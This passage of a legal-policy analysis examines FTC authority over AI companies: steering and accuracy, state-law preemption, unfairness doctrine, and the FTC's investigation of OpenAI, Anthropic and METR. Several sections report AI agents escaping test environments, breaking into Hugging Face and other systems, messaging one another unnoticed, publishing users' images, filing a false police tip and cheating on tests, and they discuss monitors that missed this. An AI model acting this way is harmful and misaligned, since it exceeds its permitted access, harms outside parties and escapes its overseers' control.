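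The three groups suggest a better remedy, publishing the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that a company gives its model before a conversation starts. These instructions already exist, so the company would not have to describe its own beliefs. An earlier order, number 14319 of July 2025, lets companies selling AI to the government disclose ideological judgements this way. But publishing the system prompt would only partly solve the problem, because it does not reveal aims that the company trained into the model.

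### Colorado's law and the preemption argument

The FTC also argues that a state law requiring deceptive steering does not excuse a company that engages in it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026) explains that, in the agency's view, Section 5 overrides state law where they conflict. The agency acknowledges that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but argues that a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a Federal regulatory scheme", and that a law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers obviously conflicts with one.

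The FTC's example is Colorado's original AI law, which it reads as a broad duty to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group even if nobody intended them. Colorado has since repealed and replaced that law, but the FTC says in a footnote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns", according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

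The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use the tools must notify the people affected. If someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, the new law determines how liability is divided between the developer and the business. It exempts AI systems that are not intended for such decisions, and none of its duties requires a company to make its chatbot say something false.

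The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more sympathetic to the FTC on this point. Its *Public Comment re* the FTC's request argues that laws like Colorado's would restrict speech by forcing companies to train models in a particular way, add caveats or withhold outputs. The ACLU replies that discrimination in hiring or lending is illegal conduct, not speech. The ACLU has the better argument about a tool that ranks job applicants. Cato's concern would apply to a law that dictated how a chatbot answers questions from the public, which Colorado's new law does not appear to do.

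A state law conflicts with a federal one if nobody can obey both, or if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The FTC's own disclosure rule undermines the case for conflict on both grounds, as Sayyed also points out. A company that adjusts its hiring tool to comply with Colorado law and tells its customers it has done so has obeyed both laws and deceived nobody. Obeying both would be impossible only if a state required steering and forbade companies to disclose it, and the FTC has not identified a state that does.

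A policy statement is also a poor way to override a state law. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF cite the FCC, which adopted a policy statement on internet access in 2005 and tried to enforce it against Comcast three years later. A federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order in 2010, noting that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". The FTC's only precedent on preemption, *Schneidewind*, concerned natural-gas pipelines, over which Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control. Congress has given the FTC no such control over AI. Executive Order 14365 separately calls for legislation to preempt state AI laws, apparently in recognition of this.

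If courts accepted the FTC's theory, it could affect laws well beyond Colorado's. Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) mentions employment laws in Illinois and California that also apply to AI. But Section 5 cannot preempt another federal statute, so companies would still have to comply with federal employment law. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a man to proceed with disparate-impact claims after he was turned down for more than a hundred jobs at employers using Workday's screening software. A company selling such software would be wise to control for discrimination and say so plainly in its sales material.

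### The government as judge of truth

To prove that a company distorted an answer, the FTC may have to decide what the undistorted answer would have been. This worries critics on the left and the right. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. In their example, a federal agency would decide that a paper had promised the truth, judge whether its politics had kept it from reporting truthfully, and require a prominent disclaimer if so.

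They and the ACLU both rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered state laws that limited how social-media platforms moderate content. The Court said it was not the government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased". The FTC would answer that it is enforcing companies' promises to their customers, which was not the issue in *Moody*. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) replies that the agency "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity".

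Szóka and colleagues have a good precedent. In 2004 the FTC's Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he saw no way to do so without evaluating the news itself. The FTC sued encyclopedia publishers over their sales methods, but never over their promises of impartiality. It did act in 1967 against Rodale Press, which had advertised that readers of its health encyclopedia would find the answer to any health problem. Szóka and colleagues accept that an AI company making similar health claims today might be liable. However, they go too far in saying that speech cannot be commercial without an economic motive, because the Supreme Court did not treat any of the *Bolger* characteristics as essential.

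The FTC can sometimes avoid judging the truth of an answer. If a company says that it gives its chatbot no political instructions, and the system prompt contains one, the company has lied about the instruction whether or not the resulting answers are right. This approach does not work when the company promises only accuracy. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources, and officials of different parties would disagree about which sources are reliable.

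The policy could be awkward to apply to answers about vaccines, for example. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now says that the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not evidence-based. If a company trained its chatbot to follow the WHO, the FTC would have to contradict another federal agency or treat the mainstream scientific view as a distortion. Later commissions would have the same power and might use it against companies whose chatbots cast doubt on climate science.

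The FTC's examples add to the suspicion that it would not be neutral, because they concern "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'", both targets of the current administration. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF also contrast the government's treatment of Anthropic and xAI. In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its products, while xAI won a $200 million defence contract shortly after Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The FTC made neither decision, so they do not show that it is biased. But a company that knows the President can remove commissioners might change its model just to avoid an investigation.

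Several commenters supported part of what the FTC is trying to do. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security think tank, gives a good reason for the agency to be involved. People now ask AI systems for financial, legal and medical guidance, so the integrity of the answers has become a consumer-protection issue. FDD even considers the draft too narrow because it concentrates on what companies do intentionally. Cato agrees with the FTC that state bills could restrict speech but disputes the agency's authority to step in. The International Center for Law & Economics appears to accept that Section 5 covers AI companies but wants substantial revisions before the FTC adopts the statement. It complains that the draft gives little practical guidance and avoids the First Amendment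 question.

Many of the opponents support the FTC's existing work. The ACLU welcomes its cases over deceptive AI marketing, and Free Press (2026), a media-policy group, contrasts those cases with a policy that would dictate what AI systems say. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF agree that ordinary deception law may apply when a company secretly designs its product to work differently from how it told customers it would. The FTC could probably have kept most of this support with a shorter statement limited to false descriptions of how a model works.

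### Whether safety training counts as steering

The FTC's definition of steering, read literally, could cover safety training. A company that trains its model to refuse requests for weapons instructions has deliberately put another aim ahead of what the user wants. The draft makes some allowance for this, and would still let companies block content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect, such as child sexual abuse material, or set limits to prevent cyberattacks.

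These allowances leave gaps because much dangerous information is lawful to publish. A textbook can legally explain how a toxin works, so a chatbot that declines to explain it is not blocking unprotected content. The company would have to rely on the FTC's broader concession that people often expect a system to have several objectives. That should be enough for an open refusal, which is unlikely to mislead users because they can see that the model is withholding information and can look elsewhere.

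Hidden safety measures are riskier for the company than open ones. If someone asks which cleaning products produce poisonous gas when mixed and the chatbot refuses to answer, the person has lost some time. If the company has trained the chatbot to pretend that no such mixtures exist, to avoid helping poisoners, the person may mix them by accident. A company might also consider giving subtly wrong instructions to people it suspects of building weapons. This could slow down a real attacker, but a wrongly suspected chemistry student would get false answers without warning. The draft gives companies a good reason to refuse openly instead, though it does not weigh the risk of alerting an attacker that the system has noticed him.

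Training that protects the company more than the public is also open to challenge, since the FTC's examples include avoiding controversy and limiting legal exposure. If a chatbot gives a vaguely reassuring answer about a blood test because the company's lawyers wanted nothing definite, it hasn't made its limits clear, and the user may put off an appointment. Declining to interpret the test and telling the user to see a doctor would make those limits clear.

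A company's marketing affects what its users expect. Buyers who read that Claude was trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure" have some notice that accuracy is not its only aim. A company that sells "unfiltered answers" would have more trouble defending an undisclosed filter. The word "safe" is hard to substantiate in an advertisement, but it would help a company defend its refusals under this policy. Published rules help less. OpenAI's rules forbid erotica, gore and contributions to violent extremism, but they are on a separate website that many users never visit. Few users would be surprised by those limits, but the FTC would expect a much more visible notice of a limit that users would not anticipate.

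## Unfair practices when AI agents harm outsiders

The FTC can also act against a company for an unfair practice, even if everything the company told the public was true. AI companies had little reason to think about unfairness until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face was a bystander, and its losses did not depend on whether it had believed OpenAI's advertising.

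The FTC could make a fairly strong case that OpenAI ran its tests carelessly, but it would have more trouble showing that the carelessness substantially injured consumers.

### The test in section 45(n)

Congress added the unfairness test to the FTC Act in 1994 (15 U.S.C. § 45(n)). A practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they must be unable to reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits must not outweigh it. The FTC can consider public policy as evidence but cannot make it the main basis for its decision. An FTC lawyer therefore could not win just by showing that the government is alarmed about AI agents.

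Congress took most of this from a statement the FTC sent it in 1980, after the agency angered legislators by proposing limits on television advertising aimed at children. According to the statement, a substantial injury usually means lost money or an unwarranted risk to health or safety. Trivial or speculative harm is not enough, and emotional distress usually is not either. But a small harm to many people can qualify, as can a significant risk of concrete harm.

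The FTC generally expects consumers to protect themselves by shopping elsewhere, so it looks for something that prevents this, such as a seller withholding critical information about a product. When it weighs benefits, it also counts the burdens a remedy would impose, including weaker incentives to innovate. An AI company would certainly cite those burdens.

### How *Wyndham* extended the test to data security

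Wyndham Worldwide franchised hotels and ran a network that connected their booking and payment systems. Hackers broke in three times in 2008 and 2009. They took data from more than 619,000 payment cards, which led to $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to Cooley (2015). The FTC sued in 2012, alleging that Wyndham's poor security was unfair and that its privacy statements were deceptive. Wyndham asked the court to dismiss the unfairness claim, lost in 2014, and appealed.

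On 24 August 2015 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit unanimously ruled for the FTC. Alston & Bird lists the arguments the court rejected. Wyndham said that the ordinary meaning of "unfair" did not cover its conduct, partly because it was itself a victim of the criminals. The judges answered that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if someone else caused it more directly. Wyndham also argued that Congress would not have needed newer laws on credit reports, banks and children's privacy if the FTC already had this power, but the court saw no contradiction.

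Finally, Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies what security it expected. The court held that the agency did not have to write a rule first. It was enough that Wyndham could foresee that a court might find its conduct failed the statutory test, and after the second break-in this should have been obvious. The judges said the test compares the likelihood and size of the harm at a given level of security with what better security would cost consumers.

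Wyndham argued that the FTC's position would also let it sue supermarkets for leaving banana peels on the floor. The court replied that a supermarket should not expect immunity if 619,000 customers had slipped on its peels.

The FTC's victory was limited because the court had assumed the agency's allegations were true. JD Supra notes that at trial the FTC would still have had to prove substantial injury, and that inconvenience to consumers would not have been enough. It also could not have relied on Wyndham's failure to meet standards from settlements with other companies. Wyndham settled in December 2015, so no court decided whether its security was unfair.

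The Wyndham decision matters to AI companies because it lets the FTC judge technical precautions under a general statute that does not mention them. Wyndham left its own customers exposed to criminals, whereas OpenAI ran the agents that broke in, and the victim was another business. The FTC would therefore find it easier to prove causation against OpenAI than against Wyndham, but harder to show that the injured party was a consumer.

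### What the companies reported in 2026

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, some agents left the isolated test environment and searched other companies' systems for the answers. Hugging Face later traced about 17,600 actions on its platform between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained "limited private data" and gained credentials for the company's internal messaging.

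The reported harm to Hugging Face's customers was limited. According to Hugging Face's account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, whose names and files suggest a connection to the test. The agents also read some operational records about search queries. Hugging Face's first disclosure, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that developers download.

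OpenAI (2026) found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. In two of those accounts, they only read data. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Anthropic then checked its own records and disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, which it did not name. Lowenstein Sandler reports that this happened in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. Four of the six affected the same organisation. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* explains that the most serious incident began with a mix-up, because a company invented for the test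 had the same name as a real one.

*AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live business data at one organisation. It also reports that in another incident a Claude model published a malicious package in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

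Another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July while performing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports no sign of access to police systems. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. It judged that this and similar incidents "had minimal real-world impact", but the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

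The incident that most clearly involved ordinary consumers received less attention. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents in its training and testing systems had sent data to outside websites, Brinsa reports. The data included 53 images uploaded to ChatGPT by people who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their content. The agents had posted the images on image-hosting sites under unlisted links, and some of the images were still public when journalists wrote about them.

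### Whether Hugging Face is a consumer

OpenAI could argue that Section 45(n) protects consumers and that Hugging Face, as a company, is not one. It could quote the FTC's 1980 statement, which explains that Congress wanted the injured consumer to be "of equal concern before the law" with the merchant injured by a dishonest competitor. On that reading, the law treats consumers and merchants as different groups.

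The FTC already counts businesses as consumers when they buy things, but Hugging Face's injury did not come from a purchase. A better precedent is *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Neovi ran a website that let people create cheques without properly checking that they owned the bank account, and fraudsters used it to draw money from strangers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held Neovi liable for an unfair practice, although many victims had never dealt with it. The decision helps the FTC show that outsiders can count as consumers. It does not settle whether a technology company with its own security team should be treated like people whose bank accounts were emptied.

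The FTC could instead base its case on Hugging Face's users. They are plainly consumers of an online service, much like Wyndham's hotel guests, and some had their datasets opened. But their injury was much smaller than Hugging Face's.

### How large the injury was

To clean up, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, partly because its engineers could not always tell harmful code from leftover test code, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The rebuild took paid staff time, and the FTC could calculate the cost. In *Wyndham*, it could cite $10.6 million in fraudulent charges.

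The law weighs an injury against benefits to consumers or competition, not against the victim's luck, so OpenAI would have a weak defense in arguing that Hugging Face came out ahead. The Indian Express' *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents* reports that the amount of data users uploaded to the company's library rose 58% in the two weeks after the attack, and that potential buyers showed interest in the company. Good publicity does not refund the cost of rebuilding servers.

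Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. He wants researchers to use it to build defences, according to *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026), so the figure does not measure the company's losses. Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. The Pulse of NH reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has filed a lawsuit over the incident, and that OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

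The FTC's best argument about injury is based on the harm the agents could have caused. Developers download models from Hugging Face and run them in their own products, so an intruder who altered a popular model could harm people who had never heard of either company. The agents held powerful credentials for several days. OpenAI would answer that they were looking for test answers and changed no public model. But nobody at OpenAI could have stopped them from changing one, because its alert came on 19 July, six days after the last action Hugging Face recorded. Whether that risk made substantial injury "likely" is a close question, and a cautious court might find that injury was only possible.

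### Whether Hugging Face could have avoided it

The FTC has a strong case on this part of the test. The agents exploited weaknesses that Hugging Face did not know about, and Hugging Face could not have known that another company's experiment was heading towards it. Its users had even less chance to protect themselves.

OpenAI could point out that the agents also used 14 credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Those users were careless, but exposing a credential does not make the later takeover of whole server clusters reasonably avoidable. The case against OpenAI would weaken more if investigators found that Hugging Face had ignored an earlier warning about the same weaknesses. Under *Wyndham*, the FTC could in principle also investigate Hugging Face's own security.

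### Whether an internal test is a practice in commerce

Section 5 covers acts or practices "in or affecting commerce". OpenAI might argue that an experiment on a research model it never intended to sell is neither in nor affecting commerce. This defence would probably fail, because OpenAI runs these tests to decide what safeguards its commercial products need, and the agents disrupted a business that serves customers across the country. The FTC does not need to show a long pattern, because the statute covers single acts, but it would probably still allege a practice of running highly capable agents without adequate supervision over several weeks.

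OpenAI might also argue that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. Fortune (2026) notes that the law is unclear on whether OpenAI's agents are an extension of the company. The security expert Bruce Schneier has asked why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The agents' legal status would matter in such a case, because prosecutors would have to prove that someone intended the unauthorised access. The FTC does not have to prove intent, and it can base its case on decisions by OpenAI's staff about which agents to run, in what environment and with what monitoring. Ferguson's view that AI agents are tools supports this approach.

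Congress also told the FTC to act in the public interest, not to settle private disputes. A complaint limited to Hugging Face's repair costs would look like a private dispute, so the FTC would need to show a wider danger to consumers.

### How to weigh the benefits of the research

Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is valuable because a company might otherwise release a dangerous model without knowing it. OpenAI says it also reported previously unknown weaknesses to a software supplier. If the FTC described the practice as "testing models for hacking ability", it would lose the argument about benefits.

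The FTC would do better to consider separately each precaution OpenAI left out. OpenAI turned off the safeguards that make its models refuse hacking requests because it wanted to measure the most they could do, which it could not have done with the safeguards on. That reason does not apply to monitoring, since a monitor that alerts a security team need not change what the model can do. OpenAI already had systems that read the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used them on many of its training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

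OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour, so it could reasonably reply that the version available in early July might have missed that behaviour. Courts also generally do not accept repairs made after an accident as evidence of fault, though they may admit them to show that a precaution was feasible. The FTC would need to establish what the older monitors could detect.

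The earlier warnings are probably the FTC's best evidence. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. In early July heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests, but the people handling the outage did not understand how the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. This resembles Wyndham's position after its second break-in, except that OpenAI's early warnings concerned its own systems and no outsider had complained. OpenAI can also argue that it had tested its isolation measures and that the agents got past them through previously unknown flaws.

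A complaint built on the missing monitors and the missed warnings would leave the testing itself alone.

### The other incidents under the same test

The 53 ChatGPT images don't raise the problem of who counts as a consumer, because the people who uploaded them were OpenAI's own users. Those users could not have prevented the posting, and publishing the images served no research purpose. The weak point in an unfairness claim is the size of the injury. A picture of someone's garden on an unlisted page has probably hurt nobody, but a medical scan or a photograph of a child might have caused harm. An investigator would need to know what the images showed and who had opened them.

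The Anthropic incidents, which affected three organisations, raise the same questions as the Hugging Face incident but caused less damage. Anthropic says a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. That explanation makes the incidents look accidental, but an ordinary setup error is also easy to prevent. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what happened.

The false murder tip would make a poor unfairness case, because it wasted hardly anyone's time and a police department is not a consumer in the ordinary sense. The dates are more useful for judging foreseeability. The model submitted the tip three days before OpenAI's disclosure, but Anthropic continued the automated testing until 28 September. By then, Lowenstein Sandler had observed that the two companies' disclosures made the risk "no longer hypothetical". A company that makes a similar mistake today will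 find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

### If the company had advertised its safeguards

Deception and unfairness are independent grounds for an FTC case, as Solove (2015) points out, and the agency can plead both over the same facts, as it did against Wyndham. A deception claim would remove most of the difficulties described above. The deceived consumers would be the AI company's customers, and the break-in would be evidence that the company's statement was false. The FTC would not have to show that Hugging Face was a consumer or that anyone suffered substantial injury.

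Suppose an AI company had told business customers in June that it tested its models "only in isolated, continuously monitored environments". If its records resembled OpenAI's, both parts of that claim would have been false, because agents had reached the internet in May and the monitors were not running on the hacking tests. The vaguer claim "we monitor our models for misbehaviour" would be a half-truth if the company monitored many training runs but not the most dangerous tests. According to Brinsa, telling a model that it has no internet access is not advertising, but promising in a sales presentation that agents run in contained environments might be.

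A bank that is about to let the company's agents into its network has an obvious reason to care how the company runs its laboratory. The company would argue that its customers do not care, and that might persuade a court in the case of someone who uses its chatbot for recipes.

Statements that a company makes after an incident can also be deceptive. In a 28 July update, OpenAI wrote that "no models planned for upcoming release" had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. A hurried reader might conclude that no commercial product had taken part, although GPT-5.6 Sol had. OpenAI's August report describes its agents copying private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI's defence is that the original announcement, on the same page as the update, named GPT-5.6 Sol.

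OpenAI also reported that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. The finding may well be sound, but it comes from one test that OpenAI designed after the incident. If OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT is 100 times safer", it would need evidence about everything else ChatGPT does.

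## The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies

FTC spokespeople have confirmed that the agency is investigating AI companies, that it sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, and that it wants testimony from Anthropic's executives. Almost everything else known about the investigation comes from unnamed sources or from the papers Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. By early December the agency had announced no lawsuit or settlement.

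### How the investigation began

The investigation probably began between June and 21 July. It opened in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

The early date suggests the FTC had another reason to start the investigation. Inc. Russia, a business magazine summarising The Wall Street Journal, reports that a senior FTC official traced it to remarks by AI executives, some of them private, that their technology could wipe out humanity. The agency wants to know whether the companies misled consumers about possible harm.

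The executives' public warnings are an odd starting point for a deception case, because sellers usually hide a danger. Their private remarks are more useful to the FTC. If an executive told colleagues that a model was dangerous while the company marketed it as safe, the FTC could use the remark to show what the company knew. The remark would have to closely match the marketing claim, though, because a fear about models that might exist in five years doesn't contradict a claim about the chatbot on sale today.

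The New York Post first reported the investigation on 30 September, and the FTC confirmed it the same day. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, an unnamed senior official told Reuters that the investigation covered the whole industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. Reuters called it the first official US enforcement action over AI agents that had escaped control. The FTC has not said whether it is also investigating Google, Meta or xAI.

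### The October demands

On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News, which credits Axios with the story in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The details come from Curi (2026), who cites an unnamed source in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to Infobae's account of her report, each demand was more than 50 pages long, compared with 20 in 2023, and requested documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

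Anthropic has since confirmed part of this in its S-1, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. According to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), the company wrote that the FTC had asked about consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. This is better evidence than an anonymous source because investors can sue over false statements in an S-1.

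On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A spokesperson confirmed this to Axios and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but would not name them. The agency didn't confirm a demand for OpenAI's executives when The Hill asked, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*. OpenAI's executives may well have received one, since Axios's source had said earlier that the FTC planned to question top executives at both companies. The FTC has not identified the Anthropic executives or given dates for their testimony.

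The FTC cannot compel the companies to testify before Congress, although CBS News wrote that it could. Witnesses who answer a civil investigative demand testify to the agency's own lawyers, in private.

Nobody has confirmed that METR has received a demand. Axios's source said only that the FTC would approach other organisations later.

The FTC is also under pressure to look at other conduct by AI companies. On 30 November three House Democrats and 34 colleagues asked it and the Justice Department to investigate Google over a plan to cut off Google Search for schools that disable AI for students. Their letter raises competition and children's privacy rather than safety claims (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

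### What happens after a demand arrives

Under section 20 of the FTC Act, staff can send a demand only if the commission has passed a resolution authorising compulsory requests on the subject and a commissioner signs the demand. These resolutions can be very broad. In November 2023 the commission voted 3–0 for one that lasts ten years and covers products and services that use AI or are claimed to. If the staff relied on it this year, they needed a commissioner's signature but no new vote.

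The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply. The FTC usually does this in general terms, but in 2017 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a demand from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which works under a similar statute, because the bureau had described its purpose too vaguely.

The company's lawyers must then meet the FTC's staff, normally within 14 days. The two sides usually argue about how much the company must hand over. Neither would gain much, for example, if Anthropic handed over the transcripts of all 141,006 test runs it searched for incidents. They might agree on a sample, a list of employees whose messages the company will search, and a timetable for delivering the rest. The commission will not consider a later objection that the lawyers did not raise at this meeting.

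A company that still objects can petition the commission to limit or quash the demand, generally within 20 days of receiving it. For demands that arrived on 14 October, the deadline was 3 November unless the staff granted more time. The commission that authorised the demand also rules on the petition, so petitions rarely succeed. The FTC also publishes petitions, usually with the demand attached, which gives a company preparing to sell shares good reason to negotiate instead.

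The FTC cannot fine a company for ignoring a demand for information. It has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, and a company that disobeys the judge can be held in contempt of court. Under *Morton Salt*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision, it is enough that the agency has authority to investigate, that the demand is reasonably definite and that the information is reasonably relevant. The judge does not consider whether the company has broken Section 5, and an agency may investigate just to reassure itself that a company is obeying the law. An AI company would therefore have little success resisting a demand by arguing that its system cards are not advertising, since the FTC is entitled to collect the facts it needs to decide that question.

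A company answers under oath, certifying that it has handed over everything the demand covers. Executives also testify under oath, with a lawyer present. They may refuse to answer if the answer could incriminate them personally, but a corporation has no such right. Testimony could be important because documents often do not explain a decision. Files might show that OpenAI left its monitors off during the hacking tests, for instance, while a witness could say who knew and whether anyone objected.

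The FTC must keep the material confidential. The material is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the agency generally cannot publish it without the company's consent, but may use it as evidence if it sues. The company may talk about the demand, as Anthropic has.

Confidentiality has two large exceptions. The FTC may share its files with other law-enforcement agencies, including state attorneys general, if they promise to keep them confidential. It also cannot withhold files from Congress, though it must tell the company when a committee asks for confidential material. Hendrix and Jackson note that Democrats take control of the House and Senate on 3 January 2027 and will then have the power to issue subpoenas. A committee chair who thought the FTC was being too lenient with an AI company could ask to see what the agency had collected.

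No law sets a deadline for finishing the investigation. The staff can recommend closing it, with or without a public letter, and can reopen it later. If they recommend a complaint, the company's lawyers normally get a chance to argue against it, first with the bureau's managers and then with the commissioners. The commission can sue only if a majority has reason to believe that the company broke the law and that a case would serve the public interest. In practice the staff often negotiate a consent order before that vote, so the public learns of the allegations and the settlement on the same day.

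### Why METR can receive a demand

METR, a nonprofit founded in 2022, knows a lot about what AI companies were aware of. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes how METR and the research organisation Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, as well as a 2026 risk assessment that involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also found that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by using hidden information.

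The FTC probably cannot sue METR, because Section 5 of the FTC Act covers "persons, partnerships, or corporations", and the Act limits corporations to those that operate for their own profit or that of their members. In 1999, the Supreme Court let the FTC pursue a non-profit dental association that brought substantial economic benefits to its profit-making members. METR has no such members, and any help its reports give AI companies in selling their products would be very different from what the dental association did.

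The FTC can demand evidence from more organizations than it can sue. Section 20 of the FTC Act has its own definition of "person", which includes any association or other legal entity, and it lets the agency send a demand to anyone who may hold relevant information. Otherwise a company could keep evidence from the agency by leaving it with a charity or a university. METR, a nonprofit, would therefore be a witness rather than a target, although headlines such as *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) name it alongside the companies.

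METR's unpublished material may be the most useful evidence. Because the Evolv case partly concerned edits to a supposedly independent report, an investigator would want to see METR's drafts, the companies' comments on them, and any limits the companies placed on what METR could test or say. Correspondence showing that METR made its own decisions would help a company that cites METR's work in its marketing. A confidentiality agreement would not excuse METR from answering the FTC, although METR could mark material as a trade secret.

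A 50-page demand would burden METR much more than OpenAI. Business Standard reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. AI companies might also share less with evaluators if they expect the FTC to see what they share, which would be unfortunate just after the White House accord committed six of them to outside assessment. The FTC could reduce the damage by asking the companies first and asking METR only for what was missing.

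### What the companies have said

OpenAI told Axios that safety remained a priority and that it would work constructively with the FTC, Infobae reports. Anthropic did not answer questions from Ars Technica, but it wrote much more in its S-1. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), the company made the filing public on 26 October, the day the FTC demanded its executives' testimony, and amended it on 2 November.

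Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies list every risk they can think of, because an investor who has read a warning will find it harder to sue later, so the warning doesn't mean Anthropic expects these outcomes. Almazora puts Anthropic's risk section at about 94 pages. But the mention of design suggests that Anthropic's lawyers think the investigation could lead to more than a correction to its advertising.

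Anthropic also wrote in its IPO filing that its public positions on AI safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", and that it could face enforcement that rivals in a similar position might escape (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It listed the FTC's inquiry among its disputes with Washington, along with its court case over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

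Parts of the same document could be used against Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An FTC lawyer could compare that sentence with Anthropic's sales pages and ask why investors received a blunter warning than customers. Anthropic could reasonably reply that it has published similar warnings for years.

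The factual passages are easier to test. Anthropic told investors that it had notified everyone affected by several breakouts from its test environments, and that it had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight. The FTC has demanded the records that would show whether these claims are true. Anthropic also warned that courts have not settled whether AI systems are products or services. That question matters a lot in injury lawsuits but hardly at all to the FTC, because Section 5 covers both products and services.

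### The Super Intelligence Force

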